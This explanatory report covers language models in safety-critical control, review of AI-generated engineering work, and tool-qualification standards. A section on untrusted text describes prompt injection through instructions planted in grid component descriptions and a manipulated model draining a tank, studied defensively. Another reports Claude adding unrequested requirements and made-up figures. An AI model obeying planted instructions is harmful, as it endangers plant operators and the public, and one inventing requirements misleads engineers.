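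Delay is one reason to keep the language model out of the fast loop. Suppose a lane-keeping function measures the car's distance from the lane centre every 0.1 seconds and corrects half of it. With current measurements, a distance of 20 cm shrinks to 10 cm and then to 5 cm. If the measurements are 0.3 seconds old, the function keeps steering the same way after the car has reached the centre. In this simplified calculation, the car moves from 20 cm left of the centre to 25 cm right and then 30 cm left. The swings keep growing, so the system is unstable, even though each correction would have been right if its measurement had been current. Gentler steering would tolerate the delay but would also react more slowly.

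The survey's other reason is that language models come with no guarantees. For many conventional controllers, engineers can prove that a limited disturbance has a limited effect. Du and Chan want to treat a language model's mistakes as such a disturbance. If θ* is the ideal setting and δ the model's error, the controller receives θ* + δ. The error changes the command by at most

|Δu| ≤ L |δ|

where L measures how strongly the command depends on the setting. Suppose that the tank's controller corrects half the difference between the target and the level at each step, which makes L equal to 0.5. If the model sets a target of 7 m instead of 6 m, each command changes by at most half a metre, and the level settles 1 m too high.

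Du and Chan call this a design template rather than a theorem, because nobody can say in general how large δ might be. A language model can return a target of 70 m as confidently as one of 7 m, so engineers can add an ordinary program that rejects any target outside a set range, such as 4 to 8 m.

A range is harder to choose if the model can also change how strongly the controller reacts. With a factor of 2.5 instead of 0.5, a tank level 2 m below its target would end up 3 m above it and then 4.5 m below, if the tank were deep enough. The range for this factor has to come from a stability analysis. Even a range chosen this way may not be enough, because rapid switching between two settings can make a system unstable even when each setting alone is stable. The survey lists switching by language models as a largely unanalysed problem.

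When a call to the model fails, the controller keeps its last settings. That is usually sensible, but a target speed of 100 km/h chosen on a dry road could still apply after rain starts. Engineers can make settings expire, so that the controller returns to a cautious default.

Another option is to have the model choose from a short list. In a ship system described in *Foundation models on the bridge* (2025), a vision-language model receives an image with numbered manoeuvres and returns one number, with 0 for holding position. It can't invent a manoeuvre, and the system uses conservative defaults if the answer is unusable. But the system calls the model only after a separate alarm, so the model can't help with hazards the alarm misses.

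The supervisor design lets engineers keep the proofs they already have for their controllers. There is much less evidence about complete systems. Du and Chan found almost no stability proofs that include the language model, and *VLM-CASE* found no built-in safety guarantee in any of the driving designs it reviews. Engineers can check a target on a digital twin first, but they also need something that limits each command while the plant runs.

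### How a safety filter changes a command

A safety filter is a conventional component that alters or blocks commands that would take the plant out of its safe region. Suppose that the water in the tank stands at 8 m and must not rise above 10 m. The remaining margin is 2 m. The filter's rule is that each step may use at most half of the margin:

allowed rise = the smaller of the proposed rise and 0.5 × (10 − level)

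If the model proposes a rise of 1.5 m, the filter cuts it to 1 m. Later proposals could go like this:

| Step | Level | Margin | Proposed change | Change after the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.0 m | 2.0 m | +1.5 m | +1.0 m |
| 2 | 9.0 m | 1.0 m | +1.5 m | +0.5 m |
| 3 | 9.5 m | 0.5 m | +0.2 m | +0.2 m |
| 4 | 9.7 m | 0.3 m | −1.0 m | −1.0 m |

The last two proposals already satisfy the rule, so the filter does not change them. If the model proposed 1.5 m every time, the level would approach 10 m without reaching it.

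A function that measures the margin this way is called a control barrier function. In the tank it is h = 10 − level, and h after each step must be at least half its previous value. For a system with several actuators, the filter looks for commands that satisfy such a rule and are as close as possible to the proposed ones. The filter works the same way whether a bad proposal came from a hallucination, a wrong unit or an attack.

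The filter depends on an accurate sensor. Suppose the sensor reads 0.4 m too low, so it shows 8 m when the real level is 8.4 m. If the model's commands are always to add as much water as possible, the readings after three steps are 9, 9.5 and 9.75 m. The real levels are 9.4, 9.9 and 10.15 m, so the tank overflows even though the filter works as designed. If engineers know that the sensor can be wrong by 0.4 m, they can use 9.6 m in the rule instead of 10 m. The first rise is then at most 0.8 m.

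The filter also depends on how the plant reacts. Suppose that rain adds 0.3 m in every step and the rule doesn't account for it. The margin falls from 2 m to 0.7 m, then to 0.05 m, and in the third step the tank overflows. Engineers can include the rain in the calculation, but the equipment must then be able to carry out the result. With a margin of 0.4 m, the total rise may be at most 0.2 m, so the tank has to drain at least 0.1 m to offset the rain. If it has no drain, no command satisfies the rule.

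A car is more difficult because it can't stop at once. Its margin has to be the distance to the obstacle minus the stopping distance, which changes with the grip of the road. *Policy Library CBF* (Kim, Okamoto and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes a filter with several fallback manoeuvres. The filter simulates them in parallel and, from those that stay within the limits, picks the one that leaves the most freedom for the proposed command. The calculation takes milliseconds. In five simulation studies, including motorway driving with sudden changes in grip, the filter was safer than the methods it was compared with. It still needs a vehicle model accurate enough to predict what each manoeuvre will do.

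A filter can also keep a robot safe without helping it finish its task. *Route-Guided CBF-QP Repair for Safe Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a filter that corrects every command just enough to avoid a collision, which may leave the robot permanently stuck in front of an obstacle. The proposed method keeps the strict safety limit but favors safe commands that lead around the obstacle.

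In traffic, both stopping and moving can be dangerous. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in San Francisco in which a driverless taxi dragged a pedestrian along the street. Because of a perception error, the car began to pull over when it should have stayed where it was. Pulling over is often a sensible fallback, but not when it relies on faulty perception.

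### When the model drives

In some robots and cars, the AI model is part of the fast loop. A vision-language-action model takes camera images and often an instruction, such as "put the cup on the shelf", and produces movements. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) describes these models as extensions of vision-language models. One method represents movements as tokens, so the model can generate a steering angle much as it generates the next word.

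Such models are trained on a huge variety of images and text, which may help them in situations that are new to a purpose-built driving system. They also have the weaknesses of language models. According to *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), they may detect objects that aren't there and brake for them, or fail to detect a pedestrian.

Alpamayo, a family of driving models from the chip maker NVIDIA, shows how slow such models can be. *FlashDrive* (2026) measured the 10-billion-parameter Alpamayo 1.5 on a powerful graphics card and then made it faster, partly by reusing calculations from earlier video frames:

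| Version | Time per decision | Distance travelled at 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 717 ms | 10 m |
| Accelerated | 151 ms | 2.1 m |
| Goal for safety-critical driving | under 50 ms | under 0.7 m |

The goal comes from the survey *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025), which described it as an unmet requirement. The accelerated model was about as accurate as the original, and collisions in simulation became less frequent.

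Engineers can also divide the work between two models. *Think at 5 Hz, Act at 20 Hz* (2026) pairs a large language model that follows the instruction with a much smaller model that steers at every step of the simulation. The car completed 2.5 times as much of its route as it did with a method that skips frames. This design resembles the supervisor design, but the fast part is also a neural network, and neither part has a stability proof.

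NVIDIA's driving software in the Mercedes-Benz CLA combines such a model with a conventional fallback. According to NVIDIA, an end-to-end AI system, which goes from sensor data to driving decisions, does the core driving, while a "classical safety stack" runs alongside it to provide redundancy and guardrails. Kundu reported in *Nvidia's Alpamayo AI platform for autonomous cars* that the CLA would be the first passenger car to feature Alpamayo. Response.jp's *自動運転AI「Alpamayo」を体験、考えて走るAIの実力…GTC 2026* (2026) describes journalists' 40-minute ride in a CLA near San José in March 2026, and NVIDIA's staff confirmed that both systems run in parallel. The car had a single Orin processor, which is much weaker than the graphics card in the *FlashDrive* test, so it presumably runs a smaller model.

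The system counts as Level 2, so the driver has to supervise it and is the final fallback. NVIDIA cites the CLA's top award from Euro NCAP, the European crash-test programme, as safety evidence. The award covers the whole car, including how well it protects people in a crash, but it doesn't show how often the AI system makes a dangerous mistake or how often the classical system corrects it.

The public evidence for Waymo's driverless taxis is much stronger, but their safety layer is also AI-based (Waymo, 2026). A diagram in Tsui's *ML at Waymo* (2026) shows a vision-language model among the components that lead to driving actions. Waymo's *demonstrably safe ai for autonomous driving* (2025) says the company trains smaller models from large ones to run in the car, and that a separate safety layer verifies each planned path. Waymo (2026) rejects driving by a single end-to-end model because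 it is hard to tell how such a model reaches its decisions. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai, who is responsible for Waymo's onboard software, adds that even the best models still hallucinate.

Tsui gives Waymo's own figures for more than 170 million driverless miles up to December 2025. Crashes with injuries, crashes with serious injuries and crashes with airbag deployment were each 82% to 92% less frequent than for average human drivers over the same distance in the same cities. The distance is large enough to provide useful evidence about injuries.

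Waymo's driving record is too short to show whether its cars have fewer fatal accidents than human drivers. Waymo had driven 200 million miles by August 2026. Human drivers would have about two fatal accidents over that distance, at the American rate of about 10 per billion miles. By the same arithmetic as for test driving, even a record with no fatal accidents would only show that the rate is below about 15 per billion miles. The figures also cover the whole service, so they don't show how much the validation layer contributes to safety.

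### Monitoring and updates

A filter's assumptions can stop being true after the plant starts running, so engineers have to keep checking them. For the tank, a program can compare each expected rise in water level with the measured rise. If a command meant to raise the level by 1 m raises it by 1.3 m, extra water is coming in, and the operator can find out before the margin is gone.

Engineers can also count how often the filter intervenes. If it used to change one command in 1,000 and now changes one in 100, the language model may have got worse, but a sensor or the weather could also be the cause. A low count is only weak evidence of safety. For example, the sensor that reads 0.4 m too low makes the margin look larger than it is, so the filter intervenes too little.

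Engineers need records to find the cause of a wrong answer or command. The governance layer in the grid assistant logs every tool call with its details and result, so Mylonas and colleagues could trace each of the 11 wrong choices. NVIDIA's Halos Safe framework for cars combines tests and fleet data into traceable safety evidence. In October 2026, Potter reported in *Volvo, Mercedes And VW Turn To Nvidia For European Self-Driving Push* that none of the European projects using NVIDIA's platform was yet running as a full commercial service.

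If monitoring shows a problem, engineers can reduce the model's authority instead of switching it off completely. For example, they can limit it to giving advice instead of setting targets until they understand what happened. This works only if the operators can still run the plant without the model, which they need to practice.

Updating the language model is easier when a separate layer enforces the limits. The grid assistant's four rules held with all four language models, and it completed 90% to 94% of its tasks, depending on the model. An operator could therefore replace the model without changing the layer, but would have to measure again how often the new model picks the wrong data. A larger model may not help at first. Mistral-Nemo was the smallest of the four and had the best results, probably because the researchers had developed the prompt with it.

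Engineers can also use the filter's corrections to train the model. In *Learning from Runtime Feedback through Failure-Bank Self-Evolution for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a filter calculates corrections to a robot's commands but doesn't apply them during data collection. The researchers train the model on these corrections and then run it without a filter. This is a fair way to test what the model has learned in research, but removing the filter from a critical system would remove the component engineers understand best. Xia found that training can also make a model worse at other things.

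It is safer to keep the filter and use the training so that it intervenes less often. Before the new version takes over, it can run alongside the old one, with its commands recorded but not executed. This will reveal plainly wrong commands, but not how the plant would have responded to the new version over a longer period, because the old version was still in control.

### Text from untrusted sources

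A language model reads instructions and data as the same kind of input. A maintenance note or a message from a supplier could therefore change what the model does, just as a tampered system description could in hazard analysis. Du and Chan warn that manipulating an instruction can change how a physical system moves.

Mylonas and colleagues tested this by placing instructions in the descriptions of grid components. The text reached the model but could not trigger an action by itself, because the governance layer reads only the model's output, treats it as a proposal and applies its usual checks. No attack in the benchmark led to the use of a forbidden tool or to an unapproved action. This is encouraging, but the benchmark has only 14 attack tasks, only one of them uses text in component descriptions, and the researchers assume that nobody has tampered with the layer itself.

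The layer supplies the numbers the operator reads, but it doesn't check everything the model writes around them, so a planted instruction might still lead the model to call a worrying value normal. Engineers can reduce this risk by giving the model only the text it needs and showing the operator where each piece of text came from. They can also give less authority to a model that must read outside text. This fits official guidance for industrial control systems, which emphasizes human oversight.

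A safety filter blocks only commands that break its rules. If a tank supplies water for fighting fires, a filter that prevents overflow will still let a manipulated model drain the tank unless engineers have also set a minimum level.

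## Can people or other models reliably review what was generated?

Someone who reviews the tank's safety filter before the plant starts could notice that its rules set no minimum level. Many checks at earlier stages also depend on a person to read a generated requirement, hazard list or trace link and decide whether to accept it. Such reviews protect a system only if the reviewer has enough time and doesn't miss the same things the author missed.

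### Documents that read like an expert's

In *Trust at Your Own Peril*, Topcu, Husain and colleagues (2025) tested whether generated engineering documents could pass for expert work. For comparison, they used teaching documents written by experts at the US Defense Acquisition University about Bulldog, an imaginary unmanned ground vehicle that detects and neutralises threats such as landmines. GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and Claude each wrote 52 passages for the same documents, and a program scored their similarity to the expert text from 0 to 1.

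Every score was close to 0 with the first two versions of the prompts, then rose to between 0.91 and 0.99 once the prompts also set the length of each answer. A length limit doesn't improve the engineering much, so a high score mainly shows that the text has the right form.

The researchers then took the passages with the highest score, which Claude had written, and compared them with the expert text by hand. They found three recurring faults:

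- Claude wrote requirements too early. The document should have described needs, but more than half of the answers to 35 prompts of this kind contained "shall" statements. One required the vehicle to work from −20 to +60 °C, with no source for either limit.
- It made up numbers. It gave the cost of one vehicle as $383 million, which is more than an F-35 fighter jet costs. The experts had written $0.60 million.
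- It added expectations that nobody had asked for, such as an arbitrary number of hours of operation without new supplies.

A reviewer would probably catch the error in the price, especially since Claude elsewhere put the cost of owning the whole fleet at $25 million. An error in the temperature limit would be harder to catch because the number looks like it came from a standard. If the army needs to use the vehicle in colder places, a reviewer will find the mistake only by asking where the number came from.

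Topcu and colleagues warn that such faults could be difficult to detect, but they didn't measure how many reviewers would miss in the passages. The models are also several generations old, and all the passages concern one vehicle. Newer models will probably avoid absurd prices, but that could make review harder in one respect, because people who rarely find mistakes may stop looking for them.

### More code than people can read

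*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a business software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues can review before it becomes part of the product.

The company reached the goal after ten months. The total number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its level in early 2025, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The company responded mainly by automating reviews:

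| Share of pull requests with | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The change is larger in absolute numbers. For every 100 pull requests before, there were about 310 by the end, and the number with no human review rose from 11 to roughly 99. People commented on about 65 pull requests, up from 39, but the number that went through without a written comment from a person rose from 61 to about 245.

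Reviewers seem to have been no more careless with AI-written changes than with others. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, those labelled as AI-written were no less likely to get a human review, and they took about 20% longer to go from first review to merging. But about 90% of all pull requests carried that label by the end, so the comparison matters less than the overall decline.

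The quality measures did not get worse. The share of changes that undo an earlier change stayed about the same, and developers did not open an unusual number of bug fixes in the two weeks after merging AI-written code. This is evidence against a sudden drop in quality. However, a fault in a braking function that appears only when the car ahead pulls away might cause no trouble in two weeks of use. He and colleagues also point out that their measures miss incidents and code that is hard to maintain.

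*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers open-source projects from 224 organisations that work on AI. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests without traces of AI, and the rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for pull requests with them. The gap disappears when the analysis weights the figures by contributor, so a few very active contributors may account for much of it.

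*On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most pull requests by people working with AI closed without an explicit review. These pull requests went through faster and with less scrutiny when they came from developers with little ownership of the code than when they came from core members. The pattern was reversed for work without AI.

None of this evidence comes from safety-critical work, where a company usually can't skip a review just because its reviewers are busy. The same pressure would more likely lead reviewers to approve changes without comment, which would still count as reviews in the records. Manufacturers could check this by measuring how long reviewers spend on each change and how many known faults they find. These figures would be better indicators of safety than the share of code that AI wrote.

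### Four ways to establish trust

Jan Bosch, Rick Kazman, Henry Muccini and Helena Holmström Olsson interviewed 18 senior practitioners in March and April 2026 for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*. The practitioners largely agreed on what a trustworthy system is, but they described four ways of establishing trust in one:

| Approach | How it works | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
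| Operational | Measure results in use and correct problems | Planning software for airline crews | One bad result may already be a disaster |
| Engineering | Test in stages, review and analyse risks | An underwater vehicle, with its task divided into some 250 testable parts | Methods lag behind the technology |
| Statistical | Accept results within a set margin and watch for drift | A defence surveillance system whose agents retry until the result is good enough | Customers struggle to define the margin |
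| Containment | Treat the model as untrusted and limit what it can reach | A government platform that never gives the model raw personal data | Extra components cost money |

An organisation can use several of these approaches at once. For emergency braking, the operational approach can't be enough, because the first sign of a fault might be a fatal crash. The engineering approach fits better, but it works only if people follow it. The consultant for the underwater vehicle described a test in which engineers had given the vehicle more autonomy without first repeating the controlled tests. The vehicle, worth $5 million, went off course after the third obstacle, and its fail-safe shut it down. An architect of driver assistance systems said, "We don't have trustworthiness at all." The architect aims for 10⁻⁸ failures per hour and thinks the methods for showing that a system achieves this don't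 exist yet.

Bosch and colleagues propose the alignment hypothesis, which holds that an organisation should give AI only as much authority as its safeguards (assurance methods, trustworthy data, containment and human oversight) can support. Exceeding that limit is dangerous, while adding more safeguards than the AI's level of authority requires creates needless work. One bank, for example, requires human approval for every AI system but uses AI only for assistance. The interviewee admitted that this slows things down and called it a deliberate choice.

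Nobody has tested this hypothesis, but it seems sensible, and the software company in the study by He and colleagues may be an example of authority growing faster than oversight. A test would need a measure of the mismatch between safeguards and authority that doesn't depend on whether something went wrong. Otherwise, people could explain any accident afterwards as a mismatch.

Some interviewees also worried about junior developers who accept AI suggestions without the experience to judge them, and about employees who leave so much thinking to AI that they lose the ability to criticise its output. If this becomes widespread, a company could find fewer faults even with the same number of reviewers.

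A telecoms architect argued that generated code and its guardrails should come from separate AI systems, for the same reason that programmers shouldn't be the only testers of their own code. This is close to the "independent eyes" principle of Bucaioni and colleagues. No other interviewee stated the idea so clearly, though two described using one model to check another's output.

The study shows how practices differ, but it can't show which works best. The sample was small, and the researchers chose it for variety. Most interviewees were senior technical people in Northern Europe, North America and Eastern Europe, with little input from legal or compliance staff. The paper lists only six interviewees under safety-critical or regulated work, including one from a bank. All the interviewees described their own organisations, and the study measured no error rates. The researchers also used a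 language model to help summarise the interviews, though they checked the summaries and treated the transcripts as authoritative.

### What a second reviewer adds

The telecoms architect's advice matters because a reviewer who shares the author's mistakes removes few of them. Suppose that a language model writes 1,000 requirements and 10% are faulty. If a reviewer misses 20% of the faults, and engineers correct the rest, 20 faulty requirements remain, or 2%. If a closely related model does the review and misses 80%, 80 remain, or 8%. In general:

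share still faulty = share faulty at first × share of faults missed

The number of faults that get past two reviewers depends on how many of the first reviewer's misses the second also misses. Suppose 100 of 1,000 requirements are faulty and each reviewer misses 20% of the faults. If their misses are independent, 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the faults remain, or 4 requirements. If the second reviewer instead misses 80% of what the first missed, 16 remain. The second reviewer may still do well when tested alone, because most of the faults it finds are ones the first reviewer also finds.

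The requirements test by Shefa and colleagues shows that a model can persistently miss problems. In the detailed results, OpenAI's GPT-5 has the best median detection rate, 47% of known problems, although the abstract attributes the best rate to an Anthropic model. Claude Opus 4.7 found a median of 33% over 100 runs on the same 13 requirements, with a range of 13% to 50%.

The published rates imply that one of these requirements was unnecessary, a problem Claude missed in all 100 runs. It also missed at least eight of nine correctness problems every time. Of two incomplete requirements, it found both in some runs and one or neither in others. Repeating a review can therefore help with faults that a model misses by chance, but not with those it consistently misses.

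A different model might recognise some of them. The results by problem type cover only Claude Opus 4.7, so they don't show how much a second model would add. Switching to another supplier's model may not be enough, because many models are trained on similar text. In Cheng and colleagues' document comparison, three different models may well have missed many of the same sections.

Engineers can measure the overlap between two models' errors by collecting actual faults from the first model and counting how many the second finds. Planting faults is easier but can make the reviewer look more reliable than it is. For example, a model may easily spot an inequality that was reversed on purpose, yet miss a special case that the first model also omitted.

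False alarms matter too, because a person has to deal with them. Suppose an AI reviewer makes 1,000 judgements, 100 of them about real problems. At Claude's median rates, it would find 33 of the problems and raise 99 false alarms, so three out of four warnings would be wrong. In the study, about half the warnings were wrong, because real problems were more common there. An engineer who has rejected 20 false alarms in a row may not read the next warning carefully.

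AI judges can do well when they have a correct answer to compare with, as in the SAFARI test, where the judge's marks agreed closely with engineers' marks. A reviewer of a new braking system has no such answer. It would also help here to follow Siddique's advice for hazard analysis and have reviewers write down what they expect to find before they open the generated document.

### A safety case and the reasons it may fail

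An assurance case is especially hard to review because its claims depend on evidence spread over many documents. Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) report in *LLMs as Judges* that the safety case for an air traffic control system can exceed 500 pages and refer to almost 400 other documents. They note that reviewers who have to extract the argument from so much text may end up checking mainly how it is presented.

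Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) makes the argument easier to see. It is normally a diagram, with rectangles for goals, parallelograms for strategies and circles for solutions. A goal is a claim, a strategy explains how the argument divides the claim into smaller ones, and a solution is a piece of evidence. The same content also fits into structured text. This small case, with invented figures, argues that emergency braking rarely brakes without need:

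```
G1  Goal: The car rarely brakes without need.
    C1  Context: software version 4.2, public roads
    S1  Strategy: consider each cause of needless braking

    G2  Goal: The controller commands braking only when
        time to collision is below 1.5 seconds.
        Sn1  Solution: proof report for the controller

    G3  Goal: False radar readings cause full braking less
        than once in 100,000 hours.
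        Sn2  Solution: 30,000 hours of test drives without
             needless braking

    G4  Goal: The brakes never engage without a command.
        (undeveloped)
```

"Undeveloped" means the engineers have not yet supported the claim. A short program can find such gaps, as well as circular arguments, in which two claims support each other.

A defeater is a reason the argument may fail. GSN distinguishes two kinds. A rebuttal is a counter-argument with its own support. For example, data from customers' cars might show that they brake fully under steel bridges about once in 20,000 hours, which would make G3 false. An undercutting defeater adds facts that weaken the argument without proving the claim false. For example, 30,000 hours without a failure show with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about once in 10,000 hours, by the same arithmetic as for test driving. The engineers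 need about 300,000 such hours to support G3.

The way the case uses G2 has a less obvious defeater. A controller that brakes when the car ahead pulls away, because the time to collision is then negative, still complies with G2. The proof report is correct, but the car brakes unnecessarily. To find this defeater, a reviewer has to think about what the formula means on the road. The engineers can then correct the requirement and the code, and add this scenario to the argument.

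### AI as author and judge of the argument

Language models can already write cases in this form. Yu and colleagues describe earlier work in which GPT-4 generated safety cases, and GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o filled in patterns that researchers had defined as formal rules. Other researchers asked GPT models to find defeaters and rated the answers on qualities such as usefulness and coherence.

Suggesting defeaters seems a good use of a model, because a person can check each suggestion and reject the bad ones. But the suggestions can't establish that no other defeaters remain. A critical review by Graydon and Lehman (2025) concluded that more research is needed to determine whether language models can do assurance work at all.

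Yu and colleagues tested language models as judges of complete cases. They gave GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash published cases from healthcare, cars and computing, all written by people. One concerned Baidu Apollo, an automated driving system. Each model reviewed the cases against four criteria from the GSN standard, in order of increasing difficulty:

1. Can a reader follow how the evidence supports each claim?
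2. Is the structure correct, for example without circular arguments?
3. Is the argument complete and unambiguous as written?
4. Is the argument convincing, or do defeaters undermine it?

The models had to describe each problem, suggest a correction and rate the case from 1 (perfect) to 5 (totally flawed). The researchers tried prompts with and without step-by-step instructions and a solved example, then assessed how coherent, useful and informative the reviews were. Most models did relatively well, with DeepSeek-R1 ahead of GPT-4.1. The models sometimes invented problems or facts, and some reviews were too general to help the people who had written the case. Yu and colleagues conclude that human reviewers are still needed.

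These results support using a model as an assistant, but none of the three measures is a miss rate. A review of the braking case could explain clearly that G4 needs evidence and suggest a sensible test, but omit the problem of negative times to collision. It might then score well on coherence and usefulness despite missing the most dangerous fault. A stronger evaluation would count how many known flaws each reviewer finds in a set of cases, including some written by a language model.

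If one model writes a safety case and a related model judges it, both might accept "30,000 hours of test drives" as strong evidence because the number is large and safety cases often cite test drives. An ordinary program could compare the hours with the claimed failure rate, but it couldn't judge whether the test routes resembled the roads customers use.

### Can the safety case keep up with updates?

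A safety case can go out of date with every software update. The architect of driver assistance systems whom Bosch and colleagues interviewed therefore wants to plan how to collect evidence over the next four or five releases, instead of verifying a single release. Language models could help by finding the claims that a change affects and drafting the new text.

Part of this doesn't need a language model. Suppose version 4.3 of the braking system changes how the radar recognises objects. If the engineers have linked each solution to the software version it covers, a program can immediately mark Sn2 as outdated and show that G3 has lost its support. This would be an improvement over a document that someone revises once a year.

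Using a language model becomes dangerous when it also repairs the argument. It might replace the outdated entry with a paragraph explaining that the radar change is small, that earlier tests remain representative and that the risk is therefore acceptable. Each statement could be true, but the paragraph would be an argument in place of the measurement the case needed. Well-written paragraphs like this are easy to approve, and a reviewer who receives them with every release is in the same position as the reviewers at the software company.

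There is also less evidence for automatic updating than for drafting. Yu and colleagues list uses of language models from earlier work, including generating and assessing cases and finding defeaters, but not keeping a case current. Until there is better evidence, engineers can let a model propose claims, defeaters and wording, but allow only test systems, verification tools and named people to add solutions. G3 would then stay unsupported until somebody repeated the test drives or gave separate evidence that the old ones still applied.

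## What do standards and regulators require?

A proof report supports a safety case only if the verifier that produced it works correctly. A faulty verifier could accept code that breaks its contract without anyone noticing. Safety standards therefore have rules for tool qualification, which specify the evidence engineers need before they may rely on a tool's output. The same rules apply to a language model that writes code.

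These standards are not law, but manufacturers follow ISO 26262 because customers and assessors expect it and because it helps them show that a car meets legal requirements. The European Union's AI Act is legally binding on companies. Security agencies also publish guidance on AI, but plant owners don't have to follow it.

### How ISO 26262 rates a tool

Engineers start with tool impact. It is TI1 if a malfunction of the tool can neither put an error into a safety-related product nor hide one, and TI2 if it can do either. They then rate tool error detection, which is their confidence that something will prevent or catch the tool's wrong output. In Analog Devices' *ISO 26262 Essentials*, TD1 means high confidence, TD2 means medium confidence, and TD3 covers all other cases. Together, the ratings give the tool confidence level (TCL):

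| | TD1 | TD2 | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TI1 | TCL1 | TCL1 | TCL1 |
| TI2 | TCL1 | TCL2 | TCL3 |

Siemens explains that TCL1 stands for high confidence in the tool, so engineers only have to qualify tools at TCL2 and TCL3.

The rating applies to one use of a tool in one project, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Demystifying EDA Support for ISO 26262 Tool Qualification*. A chatbot can be TI1 when it tidies up meeting notes but is TI2 when it writes the braking function.

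### The same code generator in two teams

Suppose that two teams have the same language model write that function in C. A careful team lists the errors the model could make and assigns a check to each:

| Possible error | Check |
|---|---|
| The threshold is 0.5 seconds instead of 1.5 | Proof against a contract that an engineer wrote from the requirement |
| The code reads a signal that doesn't exist | Compiling the function together with the rest of the software |
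| The car brakes when the car ahead pulls away | A test by someone who hasn't seen the code |
| The code contains a feature nobody requested | Tracing every part of the code to a requirement |
| The function runs too slowly | Timing on the real controller |

If the team can justify high confidence in all these checks, and the list covers the errors that matter, the model is rated TD1 and TCL1. It then needs no qualification, even though nobody can explain how it writes code.

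A developer in the hurried team reads the function for a minute, finds it sensible and merges it. The function also passes some unit tests, but the same model wrote them. These checks give little reason for even medium confidence that an error would be caught, so the rating is TD3 and the model gets TCL3, the most demanding level.

If AI increases the amount of code and human reviews become rarer, as happened at the company that He and colleagues studied, the careful team can turn into the hurried one without changing its paperwork. A TD1 rating from the start of a project may no longer be accurate a year later. An assessor should therefore ask how many known faults the checks have caught recently, as well as which checks the plan contains.

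### Could the hurried team qualify the model?

ISO 26262 does allow tools with a poor rating. Semiconductor Engineering's *For SoC ISO 26262 Compliance, Should All EDA Tools Be TCL1?* calls it a misconception that every tool has to reach TCL1, since engineers may use TCL2 and TCL3 tools if they qualify them. itemis' *Tool Qualification* lists four methods, and a language model causes difficulties with each:

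- **Confidence from earlier use.** The record counts only for the version that produced it, so a supplier's update makes it largely worthless.
- **Evaluation of how the supplier developed the tool.** The model's supplier would have to let an assessor examine its training process, and it is unclear what the assessor should compare it with.
- **Validation of the tool.** Engineers test whether the tool meets its specification. For a compiler, the definition of the programming language settles what correct output is. Nothing comparable exists for a request in English.
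- **Development under a safety standard.** This means tracing the tool's own requirements to its code, which engineers can't do with billions of trained weights.

The choice of method depends on the TCL and the ASIL. For a TCL3 tool at ASIL C or D, the standard highly recommends validation or development under a safety standard, which are probably the two hardest methods to apply here. A team would need about 3,000 functions in a row without a fault to show with 95% confidence that fewer than one in 1,000 is faulty. The arithmetic is the same as for test driving, and the team would likewise have to start again after every update.

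A company that runs its own copy of a model can at least keep the version fixed. The other problems remain, so companies have a strong reason to argue for TD1.

### Aircraft and industrial plants

Aircraft software follows DO-178C, whose companion document, DO-330, covers tools. According to Validas' *What Is Tool Classification?*, DO-330 has five qualification levels, from TQL-1, the strictest, to TQL-5. The level depends on what the tool does and how critical the software is. A tool that writes code for the most critical software needs TQL-1, which takes about as much rigour as developing that software. A tool that only checks code usually needs TQL-5, because it can miss an error but can't create one.

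Engineers need to qualify a tool under DO-178C only if they use it to skip, reduce or automate a required activity without verifying its output. They don't have to qualify a language model if they verify everything it writes as they would a colleague's code. Engineers can therefore use language models in aviation on the same basis as in the car industry, but aviation has no intermediate grade of medium confidence.

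IEC 61508, the basic safety standard for industrial equipment, has three classes for tools that engineers use during development:

| Class | What the tool does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| T1 | Produces nothing that ends up in the running program, even indirectly | Text editor |
| T2 | Tests or verifies, so it can miss an error but not create one | Test tool |
| T3 | Produces output that contributes to the running program | Compiler |

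A language model that writes code for a tank controller is a T3 tool, however well the engineers check its output. They need evidence that the tool meets its specification or, if they have none, effective measures against the faults it could cause. In practice, this leads to the same independent tests and proofs as in a car.

### The burden moves to the checkers

The careful team doesn't need to qualify its model, but it might need to qualify Frama-C. A fault in Frama-C could hide an error, so it is rated TI2, and if no later step would reveal the errors it missed, it is rated TCL3. Qualifying a verifier is much more realistic than qualifying a language model, because a verifier has a specification and its version can stay the same for years. But the team has to include every program the proof depends on, which in FORGE would include the transformation programs.

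The TCL table also doesn't account for how often a tool makes mistakes. Suppose a project needs 10,000 functions and its checks catch 99% of faulty ones. A conventional generator that gets one function in 100,000 wrong would leave an average of 0.001 faulty functions undetected, while a language model that gets one in 20 wrong would leave five. Both tools can be rated TD1 because the checks catch the same share of faulty functions. The low TQL-5 requirement for checking tools in aviation raises the same concern, since a checking tool's failures matter more when the code contains more errors. Companies could address this by measuring the model's error rate and limiting how many faults may remain.

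This route works much less well for a hazard analysis. The careful team can compare code with a contract, but it has no complete list of hazards to check an analysis against. ISO 26262 requires an independent review of the hazard analysis, but a reviewer may overlook missing hazards, so TD1 would be hard to justify.

Engineers could do their own complete analysis and compare their list with the model's. Suppose they find 40 hazardous events and the model finds 50, with 35 on both lists. The model found 87.5% of the engineers' events. If it also found 87.5% of all the events that exist, there are about 57 in total. The two lists together contain 55, so both missed about two. This estimate assumes that the engineers and the model miss events independently. If both tend to miss the same unusual situations, the real total is higher. This method also saves the engineers no work, although it gives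 them 15 events they had missed.

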